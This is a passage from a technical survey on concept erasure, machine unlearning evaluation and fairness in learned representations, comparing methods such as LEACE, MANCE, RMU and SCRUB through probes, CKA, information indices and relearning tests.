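The autoencoder's result stayed the same because its 512-number code is smaller than the original state and the edit has no exact inverse. That result, 77.1%, is still well above chance and above what the topic explains. Other attacks may also work without an exact inverse. Someone with a code and the decoder can compute two candidate originals, one for each concept value, and check which looks more like a real representation. If the code were independent of the concept, this comparison would reveal nothing about it.

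### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger also tried to make their edit irreversible with LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions and deletes the rest. Training minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups, summed over five Gaussian kernels whose bandwidths range from one eighth to twice the average distance between vectors. The final version first removes the linear information with a form of LEACE, because approximately matching the groups' distributions had left too much of it.

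As with LEACE, however, the vectors of actual texts usually remain distinct after the projection. An attacker with the original model and a list of candidate texts could project each candidate's vector and look for a match.

Saillenfest and Lemberger measured leakage by the average accuracy of the scikit-learn network and by *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the concept labels to someone who has the representations and learns to predict the labels along the way. A longer description means the concept is harder to learn. On BIAS IN BIOS, the two measures ranked the methods differently.

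| Edit | Gender accuracy | Description length (thousand bits) | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 2.7 | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 192.2 | 65.5% |

LEOPARD with 50 dimensions removes the most gender information when measured by accuracy, but less than FaRM and KRaM when measured by description length. Accuracy depends only on whether each of the probe's final guesses is right, while description length also depends on the probe's confidence and on how quickly it learns. A developer could defend either ranking by reporting only the measure that supports it.

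### MANCE

Avitan and colleagues assume that natural representations occupy only a small, curved part of the space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays there. Their method, MANCE, trains a network to predict the concept and uses its gradient to choose how to move each vector. A vector can move only along directions in which nearby natural vectors vary, and by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours in each round. MANCE runs for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eight. The strongest version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and the covariance projection first.

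The evaluation covers 119 settings, of which 39 are text settings (the combinations of 13 language models and three concepts described above) and 80 use face photographs. An edit counts only if it stays within a set limit, such as a loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy on a control concept. With a one-point limit, average leakage in the text settings was 19.1 points after LEACE alone and 1.5 points after LEACE and MANCE. With a three-point limit, average leakage after MANCE++ was 0.1 points in the 37 of 39 text settings where it stayed within the limit.

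The restriction to natural directions made a clear difference. A version that could take steps in any direction, with the same average size, left 6 to 10 points and exceeded the budget in many settings.

These leakage figures are probably too low. The probe is the same small network that failed on Gemma-3-12B, and Avitan and colleagues trained it for at most 200 steps. It also belongs to the same family as the network that guides the edit, so the evaluation lacks the independent check that a support vector machine provided for Obliviator. For each method that works in steps, they also report the step with the lowest leakage on the test set, and picking the lowest of up to 60 noisy scores biases the result downwards. The standard error is about one point in the text settings, which have 2,400 test examples, and almost three points for a balanced attribute in the photograph settings, which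 have only 300. Both are larger than the half-point margin within which the study counts a concept as "at chance".

The comparison with Obliviator is also unclear because two sets of results in the paper disagree. In one, Obliviator stayed within the one-point budget in only 13 of the 39 text settings and left no leakage in those 13. In the other, it stayed within the budget in all 39 and left an average of 4.3 points of leakage. Avitan and colleagues describe their scores as measurements under a fixed probe protocol, not as guarantees.

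### Comparing leakage across studies

The studies all report "leakage", but they measure different things.

| Study | Main measure of leakage | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | scikit-learn network; description length | average of five runs |
| Akbari and colleagues | two-layer network and support vector machine | highest of ten accuracies |
| Simai and colleagues | five-layer network | highest of three accuracies, for the best of five trained edits |
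| Avitan and colleagues | small network, at most 200 training steps | lowest-leakage step within the budget |

Taking the highest probe accuracy is right for a claim of absence, since one successful probe refutes it. Akbari and colleagues come closest to this standard. Simai and colleagues follow it for the probes, but they train each edit five times and keep the run with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage. Their extra probes and permutation tests partly offset this selection. Two points of leakage in one study may therefore be worse or better than two points in another, and only a test with the same probes and data would show which.

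### What removal costs

If the task and the concept are correlated, removing the concept completely also removes information needed for the task. Suppose that half of a set of tweets are in African-American English (AAE), and that 80% of these are happy, compared with 20% of the others. A classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect must label the same fraction q of each group as happy. If q is between 20% and 80%, the classifier mislabels at least 80% − q of the AAE tweets and at least q − 20% of the others, for an average of at least 30%. The minimum error is higher for any other q, so no method that completely removes dialect can exceed 70% accuracy.

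Akbari and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with Obliviator. They varied the share of happy tweets written in AAE and set the share for sad tweets so that the two added up to 100%. The table gives sentiment accuracy at different stages of erasure.

| AAE share of happy tweets | Before erasure | When race accuracy reached 65% | When race accuracy reached 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
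| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Removing race lowered performance by less than one point when there was no correlation and by almost 15 points when the correlation was strongest. Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to a biased estimate of HSIC in skewed samples. If the test tweets had the same skew, the 70% limit means that even a perfect estimate would not have avoided all of the loss. But the limit is well above 57.8%, so the method or the representation must account for much of the rest.

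Results from other methods confirm that some of the loss of profession accuracy is avoidable. On BIAS IN BIOS with BERT, Simai and colleagues compared edits that lowered gender accuracy to about 56%. Their autoencoder kept about 74% accuracy on professions, while Obliviator kept about 61% with task labels and 56% without. The loss also depends on the language model. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator, when given task labels, could remove gender from DeepSeek's representations with only a mild loss of accuracy on professions. They conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model entangles gender and profession and need not reflect a link in the real world.

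Each method has a setting that trades removal against usefulness. For the autoencoder, it is the weight λ. Increasing λ to 5, from a value between 0.1 and 0.5, lowered profession accuracy from about 76% to 72% and gender accuracy to 54.7%. For LEOPARD, the setting is the number of dimensions. Avitan and colleagues instead fix the acceptable damage in advance, which shows most directly where removal is hard. With a one-point limit on damage, MANCE++ could edit 39 of 40 facial attributes when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the target, but only 19 when they were the five most correlated.

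Removing the last few points of leakage takes the most time. On original BERT representations, Obliviator without task labels needed 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance. With fine-tuned BERT, going from 63% to chance took 4,226 of the 4,364 seconds. A developer who stops as soon as a weak probe reaches chance saves most of this time and keeps more task accuracy, so a weak check also makes removal look faster and less damaging to the task than it is.

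The same problem affects comparisons that hold leakage fixed. Pont and Garth trained a transformation that separates the task from the concept before another method erases the concept. Among edits with linear leakage below 10%, they measured accuracy in the group where the task classifier does worst. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, this accuracy was 13.7% with LEACE alone and 74.5% when their transformation was applied first. The average gain across four datasets and seven erasure methods was 21.9 points. But the comparison equalises only linear leakage. If the transformation left more nonlinear information about the concept in the representation, part of the gain could come from removing less of the concept.

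## Unlearning: output tests, representation tests and relearning

Unlike the edits in the previous section, which change the vectors a model produces, *unlearning* changes the model itself to remove what it learned from part of its training data. People may demand that a company delete their photographs from a model, or a developer may want a language model to lose hazardous knowledge. Researchers call the data to remove the *forget set* and the rest the *retain set*. A developer can train a model from scratch on the retain set alone, which gives a *retrained model*, but this is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead try to approximate the retrained model by adjusting the existing one.

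### Activations and weights

Claims of unlearning in image classifiers usually concern a whole class, such as aeroplanes. The concept Z is then 1 if an image shows an aeroplane and 0 otherwise, and R is the network's representation of the image. Each image gives one pair (R, Z), so all the measures described so far apply.

For a language model, Z is the right answer to a question, such as which of four options is correct, and R is the model's representation of the question. The question determines the answer, so a more powerful probe is not always a better test. A probe's success is evidence of the model's knowledge only if the probe is too simple to answer the question by itself and succeeds on questions outside its training data.

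In both cases R consists of *activations*, the numbers that a network computes for a particular input. Knowledge is stored in the *weights*, which are the same for every input. Covariance, HSIC, distance correlation, mutual information and probes all need a sample in which R and Z vary, so they can't be applied to the weights of a single model.

Let D be 1 if the developer trained on the forget set and then unlearned it, and 0 if the developer trained without it. Unlearning is perfect if the final weights are independent of D, meaning that they have the same distribution in both cases. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) calls this goal strong unlearning. Checking it directly requires many models, because each trained model provides only one draw from its distribution. Auditors therefore mostly test outputs and activations,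 or observe how the model responds to further training.

### Output tests

The usual output tests measure accuracy on the forget set and the retain set. Many evaluations add a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data.

Jeon and colleagues showed that a model can do well on output tests of unlearning when only its last layer has changed. They took a ResNet-18 image network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and retrained only the last layer to copy the original outputs with one class excluded. This took 6.2 seconds, about 30 to 60 times less than the methods they compared it with. Of the six methods, it did best against the membership attack and came second in how closely its outputs matched those of a retrained model. But the representations feeding the last layer were identical to the original ones, so they depended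 on the class exactly as much as before.

Established methods can pass in the same way. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested a method that trains the network on random labels for the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% whether the method could change the whole network or only the last layer. Accuracy on the other classes was 92.9% when it could change the whole network and 93.4% when it could change only the last layer.

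Their explanation starts from *neural collapse*, in which the representations of each class gather around the class mean late in training, and the last layer's weight vector for that class points towards the mean. Gao and colleagues prove that if the means stay fixed, a common method that raises the loss on forgotten images makes this weight vector point directly away from its class mean. The classifier then never picks the class, although the representations of the forgotten images still form a tight cluster.

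The standard output test for language models is a multiple-choice exam. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still treats an accuracy of about 25%, equivalent to random guessing, as the ideal result.

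An accuracy of 25% doesn't even show that the model's choice is independent of the right answer. Suppose a model picks the right option 25% of the time and otherwise picks the next option in the list, going back to the first option after the last. Its accuracy is at chance, but its choice provides 1.19 of the 2 bits needed to identify the right answer.

The result also depends on the form of the question. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) used RMU to remove 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The model then correctly answered 7% of open-ended questions about these concepts, but 43% of multiple-choice questions.

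### Linear probes and the retrained reference

Gao and colleagues then tested the representations by freezing each unlearned network and training a new linear classifier on its last-layer representations, using images from every class. They also assigned each image to the class whose mean representation was nearest. This test is linear too, because the points equally far from two means form a flat boundary.

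The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after unlearning one class of CIFAR-10. SalUn is a version of the random-label method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forgotten images. SCRUB trains the network so that its outputs differ from the original model's on forgotten images and match them on the rest. NegGrad+ raises the loss on forgotten images while keeping it low on others.

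| Model | Output | Linear probe | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |

A linear probe on the retrained model recognises the class 77% of the time, although the model's training data contained no images of it. This happens because features useful for other classes also respond to new ones. A network trained to recognise birds and ships responds to wings and open sky, which helps to separate aeroplanes from frogs. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the probe did better on the retrained model (85%) than on the original (75%).

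The influence of training data should therefore be measured as the excess dependence over the retrained model. This excess is about 15 points for SalUn and random labels and slightly below zero for SCRUB. Zero dependence is the wrong standard because a network would have to represent aeroplanes with the same distribution of vectors as all other images, and training on those other images does not push it to do so. Even a model trained without the class would fail.

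This excess is meaningful only if the auditor uses the same probe on both models. Two other studies also tested retrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Jeon and colleagues trained a new last layer on 2% of the data and got at most 41% on the forgotten class. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, got 45% with a linear probe trained for ten passes through the data. Comparing one study's unlearned model with another study's retrained model could produce a difference of more than 30 points unrelated to unlearning.

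A retrained model is a less suitable target if the aim is to remove a dangerous ability. A model trained without certain documents may still infer their contents from other sources, so a developer may want less information to remain than retraining would leave. Gao and colleagues try to do this by fixing each class's last-layer weights to the class mean, so that a method can't succeed just by rotating a weight vector. With this change, the probe's accuracy fell to 31% for UNSIR, a method that damages the network with artificial noise and then repairs it. They report that probe accuracy is consistently lower for their versions than for the retrained model, but on this task it was lower for only three of the five. SalUn and random labels stayed at about 85%.

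### The Information Difference Index

A linear probe could miss nonlinear information about the forgotten class. The *Information Difference Index* (IDI) of Jeon and colleagues estimates the mutual information between Z and the representation at each layer. It uses InfoNCE, which trains a network to score real pairs above shuffled ones. For each layer, this network has the architecture of all later layers plus a linear layer, and its weights start at random values.

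The scoring network is nonlinear at early layers, but only its linear part remains at the last layer. Because of this restriction, the estimates are closer to usable information for networks of this design than to mutual information.

Let Iᵤ, Iᵣ and Iₒ be the estimates for the unlearned, retrained and original models, each summed over the layers. Then

IDI = (Iᵤ − Iᵣ) / (Iₒ − Iᵣ).

An IDI of 1 means that the unlearned model retains as much information as the original, 0 means as much as the retrained model, and a negative value means less than the retrained model. The method that changes only the last layer has an IDI of exactly 1 because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

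| Method | CIFAR-10, one class | ImageNet, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On CIFAR-10, every method in the table brought output accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.1% or less. The index still separates the methods clearly. Both the index and Gao and colleagues' linear probe show that SalUn leaves the class almost intact, while SCRUB comes close to retraining. But SCRUB retained about half of the excess information on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so a good result on a small dataset may not carry over to a larger one. COLA, which Jeon and colleagues designed alongside the index, pulls the representations of each retained class together until the forgotten images merge into those clusters.

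An IDI of zero is weaker evidence than it appears. The index adds up differences across layers, so extra information at one layer can cancel a deficit at another. Each estimate is also a lower bound on mutual information, and the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the true difference in either direction. If the scoring network is harder to train on the unlearned model, the index will be too low. Repeated runs on CIFAR-10 gave standard deviations below 0.03, which shows that the index is stable but not that it is accurate.

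### Similarity to retrained models

Two other audits compare whole representations with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For two models' representations R and R′ of the same inputs,

CKA = HSIC(R, R′) / √(HSIC(R, R) · HSIC(R′, R′)).

The value lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not include the concept Z. A high value is now desirable because it means the unlearned model represents inputs much as a retrained model does.

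Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 to 300 classes from networks trained on ImageNet. They tested the representations with CKA, which can use a linear or nonlinear kernel, and with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is nonlinear. When they removed 100 random classes, all nine unlearning methods produced representations closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

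DUCK was one of the most successful methods by output accuracy. It moves the representation of each forgotten image towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. On three other image collections, its CKA with the retrained model was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for the original model before unlearning. Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn scored about 0.10 or less, but they had badly damaged the network, and accuracy on the retained classes fell from 80% to between 11% and 20%.

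The original model's high score shows that this test is too easy. ImageNet has so many similar classes that removing 100 at random barely changes what a network learns. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the 100 classes most similar to those in a collection of bird photographs, then measured how well nearest neighbours could identify the birds. Accuracy was 43% with the original model, 24% with the retrained one and 34% after DUCK, so DUCK produced only about half the drop that retraining did.

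Two models trained on the same data from different random starts also differ, and a comparison with a single retrained model can't account for this variation. Yong and colleagues used ten retrained models on CIFAR-10 to measure it. They used linear CKA at the last layer before the output, with an eleventh retrained model as a control.

| Model | Output accuracy on forgotten class | Linear probe on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models, forgotten images |
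|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 0.63 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 0.02 |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 |

Pairs of retrained models had a CKA between 0.78 and 0.84 on the forgotten images. All seven unlearning methods in the study scored below this range, while the control did not. Yong and colleagues treat the test as one-sided: a value outside the range shows that the model differs from a retrained one, but a value inside it does not prove that the model has forgotten the images.

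A low CKA doesn't show that information about the class remains, either. UNSIR damaged the whole network, leaving it with 28% accuracy on the retained classes, so it has almost no similarity to the retrained models. SCRUB differs from retraining by CKA but matches it almost exactly under the linear probe. These results refute the claim that SCRUB is equivalent to retraining, but not the weaker claim that it leaves no more linearly readable information about the class than retraining does.

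The parity example shows why the two measures can disagree. With two coordinates, dividing R₂ by 100 keeps all the information about parity, while deleting R₂ removes all of it. Linear CKA with the original representation is 0.71 after either edit, so it barely distinguishes them.

### The probe check on hazardous knowledge

In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues measured answers, but they also trained linear probes on models after RMU and reported that the probes could not recover the unlearned knowledge. This check was stricter than those in most evaluations at the time, but the result supports only a claim about linear probes on the activations tested.

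There are two reasons not to extend the claim to the whole model. RMU pushes activations on unwanted text towards random vectors, which directly changes the probe's inputs, but the weights that would otherwise have produced an answer may still be there. The number of questions also limits the probe. The benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, while the representations of Zephyr-7B, a language model often used to test RMU, have 4,096 coordinates. With fewer questions than coordinates, the probe's failure on new questions is informative only if the same procedure succeeds on the original model.

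Later evaluations recovered hazardous knowledge after RMU had lowered benchmark accuracy to chance. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), most of the recovery methods left the weights unchanged, so anything they recovered must already have been stored in the model. The failed probes therefore had not shown that the knowledge was gone.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also exaggerate recovery. A forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, examined the answers behind these accuracy gains and judged only 40% to 47% genuine. The rest had contradictory reasoning or garbled text. An auditor should therefore read the answers before concluding that knowledge has returned, just as a probe's success needs to be checked against a control task. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that current evaluations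 can't settle whether a language model has forgotten something.

### Relearning as evidence about weights

Even a perfect test of activations can miss knowledge in the weights. The two units that compute Z in the parity example output the positive parts of R₁ + R₂ and −R₁ − R₂. If a developer subtracts 10 from each unit's input, both units output zero for every input, so the layer's output is independent of Z. But the weights that add the coordinates have not changed, and undoing the two subtractions restores the concept completely. Independence prevents anyone who sees only the layer's output from recovering Z, but it doesn't stop someone who can edit the model.

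A relearning test checks for such stored knowledge by training the unlearned model a little further. If the model regains the ability much faster than one that never had it, the new data can't explain the difference, so the weights must have retained something useful.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in networks small enough to inspect directly. They trained two-layer networks to evaluate logical formulas. A formula was true if at least one of its clauses was true, and a clause was true if all of its variables (four, for example) were true. Earlier work had shown that the first layer's weights visibly encode the clauses, so Kodama and colleagues could check whether the weights still encoded an erased clause.

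They compared three erasure methods. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. The table shows the median number of epochs until a network again detected at least 80% of the cases where the target clause was true. Training stopped after 60 epochs. Weight distance compares the clause's encoding before and after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated.

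| Erasure method | Weight distance | Training on target clause | Training on other clauses | Training on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 7 | 37 (46% of runs) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.00 to 0.02 | 10 | 14 (83% of runs) | 10 |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 | never | never |

After gradient ascent and task vectors, the networks no longer detected the clause, but its encoding in the weights was almost unchanged. Many detected the clause again after training only on other clauses. The distilled networks, whose weights had no trace of the old encoding, never detected it again after such training.

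The score counts only correct detections, so a network that answered "true" to every input would pass. Training only on examples of the target clause could encourage a network to do this. The results for training on other clauses are more convincing, since the distilled networks received the same kind of training and did not pass.

Kodama and colleagues also calculated, for each clause and unit, the share of the weight change during recovery that lay along the line of the original erasure. After task-vector erasure, the average share was between 0.91 and 1.00. For a clause of four variables, movement in a random direction would give about 0.42. The share would be the same whether the weights moved back or further away, but the networks regained the clause, so training probably reversed the erasure.

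Nobody can read the weights of larger networks in this way, so tests of those networks rely more on comparison with retrained models. Yong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models further with five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until accuracy on that class reached 90%. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. Models unlearned with SSD took 25 to 35 epochs, and those unlearned with POUR-D, a relative of POUR-P, took 15 or 16 in the two of three runs that succeeded. The unlearned models also kept more of their accuracy on the other classes than the retrained models did, which suggests that their weights still held useful information about the forgotten class.

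Relearning speed alone would have been misleading. SCRUB reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten class in only four or five epochs, but by then its accuracy on all other classes had fallen to zero. A network that assigned every image to the forgotten class would get the same scores.

Slow relearning does not prove that a representation lacks the information. The Amnesiac model did not recover in any of three runs, yet a linear probe recognised the forgotten class 75% of the time, compared with 45% for a retrained model. In the parity example with the disabled units, ordinary training would fail completely because the units never switch on. Small changes to their weights do not change the output, so the gradient for those weights is zero.

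Suslik and colleagues trained unlearned language models on a few paragraphs about each erased concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unlearning method RMU had lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 23%, slightly below chance. After this training, accuracy with RMU and other earlier methods rose to between 70% and 76%. They attribute part of this recovery to the embeddings, the input vectors that represent words or word fragments, because the earlier methods left them unchanged. When they removed concept-related components from both the embeddings and later layers, accuracy after relearning was only 35%.

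The comparison had no reference model trained without the concepts, so some of the recovered accuracy may have come from the paragraphs. The 35% result suggests that the paragraphs alone did not teach most of the answers. But altering the embeddings of a concept's key words could make it harder to learn anything new about the concept, so the comparison may overstate how much of the original knowledge was stored there.

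## Fairness: independence overall and independence within groups

Unlearning needs a retrained model as its standard because even a model that never saw the forget set represents part of it. Fairness also raises the question of how much dependence is legitimate. If one group repays loans more often than another, a representation that predicts repayment also carries information about group membership. Let Z be a protected attribute such as race or gender, Y the true outcome, such as whether an applicant repays, and Ŷ the decision of a classifier that sees only the representation R.

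### Demographic parity and equalised odds

*Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive decisions in both groups. A classifier's *disparity* is the difference between the two rates:

Δ = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0)|.

If R is independent of Z, then Δ is zero for every later classifier, because Ŷ is a function of R. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) proves this with the data-processing inequality. The paper adds that if R is independent of several protected attributes jointly, parity holds for every subset of them.

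*Equalised odds* compares only people with the same true outcome. Both groups must have the same approval rate among those who would repay, and the same rate among those who would default. Every classifier applied to R satisfies this if R is independent of Z within each value of Y.

Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 80 in group 1 and 40 in group 0 would repay. The representation is a single bit, and the lender approves everyone whose bit is 1.

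| Approved | Group 1, would repay (80) | Group 1, would default (20) | Group 0, would repay (40) | Group 0, would default (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit A | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Bit B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Bit A equals the outcome, so it satisfies equalised odds, but a lender using it approves 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. With bit B, the lender approves 60% of each group, so the bit is independent of Z. But the lender then approves only 75% of the reliable applicants in group 1 and all of them in group 0.

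The association between outcome and attribute is

β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0),

which is 0.4 here. Bit B misjudges 40 of the 200 applicants, and no decision rule with demographic parity can do better. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) gives the corresponding limit for probability forecasts. If R is independent of Z, the expected log loss on Y is at least |β| times the entropy of Z, even if the original data determine Y. In the example that is 0.4 bits per applicant.

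Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, discuss the objection that parity lets a decision-maker select the best candidates from one group and random ones from the other. They answer that a later classifier cannot do this if R contains almost no information about the group. But an encoder that sees Z could do it by recording the true outcome for one group and a random bit with the same frequency for the other. R would then be exactly independent of Z.

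### What the label reveals and what the representation adds

He and colleagues study the same distinction as a privacy problem. A hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Y is the diagnosis, and Z is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Because chest tubes treat pneumothorax, anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube, which He and colleagues call *imputation*. *Conditional leakage* is what R reveals about Z among patients with the same diagnosis, and this is the dependence that can break equalised odds.

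The label alone has a fixed AUROC for the attribute. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of patients with pneumothorax among those with and without a tube. Draw one patient from each group and guess that the one with pneumothorax has the tube, counting ties as half. The probability of being right is

π₁(1 − π₀) + ½[π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)] = ½ + β/2.

If β is negative, the guesser reverses the rule, so the best AUROC from the label is ½ + |β|/2. If there is no conditional leakage, no score computed from R can exceed this AUROC. The score's distribution then depends only on the diagnosis, so its AUROC is ½ + β(a − ½), where a is the probability that a patient with pneumothorax scores higher than one without. Since a lies between 0 and 1, this is at most ½ + |β|/2.

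An attack that scores above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but a score at or below it does not rule leakage out. In the parity example, suppose the developer deletes R₂ and releases R₁, which is independent of Z. If the task label is R₂, then β is zero and the ceiling is 0.5. An attack on R₁ alone scores exactly 0.5, yet anyone who also knows the label can determine Z without error. He et al. therefore use a *conditional AUROC*, which gives the attacker the label and compares only people who share it.

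### Why overall and within-task guardedness conflict

Suppose a linear score of R has no linear leakage within either outcome. Its average is then g₁ for people with Y = 1 and g₀ for people with Y = 0, whatever their group. In group z, a share π_z has Y = 1, so the group's average score is g₀ + π_z(g₁ − g₀). The averages of the two groups differ by

β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness over the whole population requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score has the same average for both outcomes and no linear task signal remains. A developer who wants to keep that signal must give up one of the two kinds of guardedness.

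The conflict remains with a stronger eraser, because the same argument applies to every bounded function of R. If R is independent of Z both overall and within each outcome, and β is not zero, then R is also independent of Y. If β is zero, a useful representation can satisfy both conditions, but neither condition implies the other.

The algebra also shows which group LEACE puts at a disadvantage by enforcing the overall condition. Suppose a linear score separates the two outcomes by d in each group. To make the group averages equal, LEACE has to shift one group's scores relative to the other's by βd. In the X-ray example, patients with a tube then score lower than patients with the same diagnosis but no tube, which makes it harder to tell treated patients with pneumothorax from untreated patients without it.

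### Task-conditional LEACE

The covariance c between R and Z has three parts:

c = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(t₁ − t₀).

- q is the share of people with Y = 1.
- c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between R and Z within each outcome.
- ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares with Z = 1 within each outcome.
- t₀ and t₁ are the mean representations for each outcome.

The last part exists only because the outcome is associated with both R and Z. LEACE removes the direction of the total covariance. TC-LEACE, an alternative from He et al., removes the directions of the within-outcome covariances c₀ and c₁ and leaves the last part alone. Like LEACE, it whitens, projects and unwhitens, and it is the smallest affine edit that makes both within-outcome covariances zero. The same map applies to every vector, so the developer does not need anyone's outcome when releasing a representation.

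The method is designed not to guarantee overall linear guardedness, so it is the wrong choice if the recipient should not be able to infer Z even through Y. To fit it, the developer needs examples labeled with both Y and Z, with enough people in each of the four combinations. It may remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Like LEACE, it does not protect against nonlinear predictors.

### Results on chest X-rays and face photographs

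He and colleagues tested both edits on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of the others, so β is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886. The table shows AUROC on new patients for representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

| Prediction | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
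| Tube, within diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis, logistic probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common audits here. A linear probe scores 0.5 on the fitting data, as it always does after LEACE, and the attack without the diagnosis scores 0.804, below the ceiling. But an attacker who compares patients with the same diagnosis still scores 0.771. TC-LEACE leaves about the same conditional leakage but avoids 76% of the linear probe's loss on pneumothorax. An auditor who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE reveals more about treatment, beyond the diagnosis, than LEACE does.

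Part of the logistic probe's success comes from estimation error, because the edits were fitted on other patients. When He and colleagues fitted the edits on the released vectors themselves, the probe scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The proof predicts the leakage that remains after LEACE.

A third edit, proposed earlier for medical images, increased the leakage. It subtracts from each vector what a regression on the sensitive attribute predicts. For patients with a tube, this amounts to subtracting the average difference between patients with and without tubes, much of which reflects pneumothorax. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the subtraction moves only those with a tube, which makes them easier to identify. A neural attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and also rose with the two other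 models tested.

The medical evidence comes from only one pair of variables. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and He and colleagues had already explored these data before fixing their hypotheses. They also ran a broader test on the 85 attribute-task pairs from the CelebA face photographs, with |β| between 0 and 0.684. After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged 0.860 to 0.900 across the four image models. LEACE left 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC's excess over 0.5.

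TC-LEACE helped mainly where the association was strong. In the third of pairs with the largest |β|, it removed about two thirds of the linear probe's loss on comparisons between groups. It made almost no difference in the middle third and did slightly worse than LEACE in the lowest third. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A developer can therefore estimate β first and use LEACE when β is close to zero, unless the audit also requires guardedness within each outcome.

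### Testing independence within groups

An auditor of equalised odds must test whether R depends on Z given Y. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no general test exists when Y is continuous, such as a person's income. If a test raises a false alarm in at most 5% of samples whenever R and Z are conditionally independent given Y, then its power against every form of conditional dependence is also at most 5%, at every sample size.

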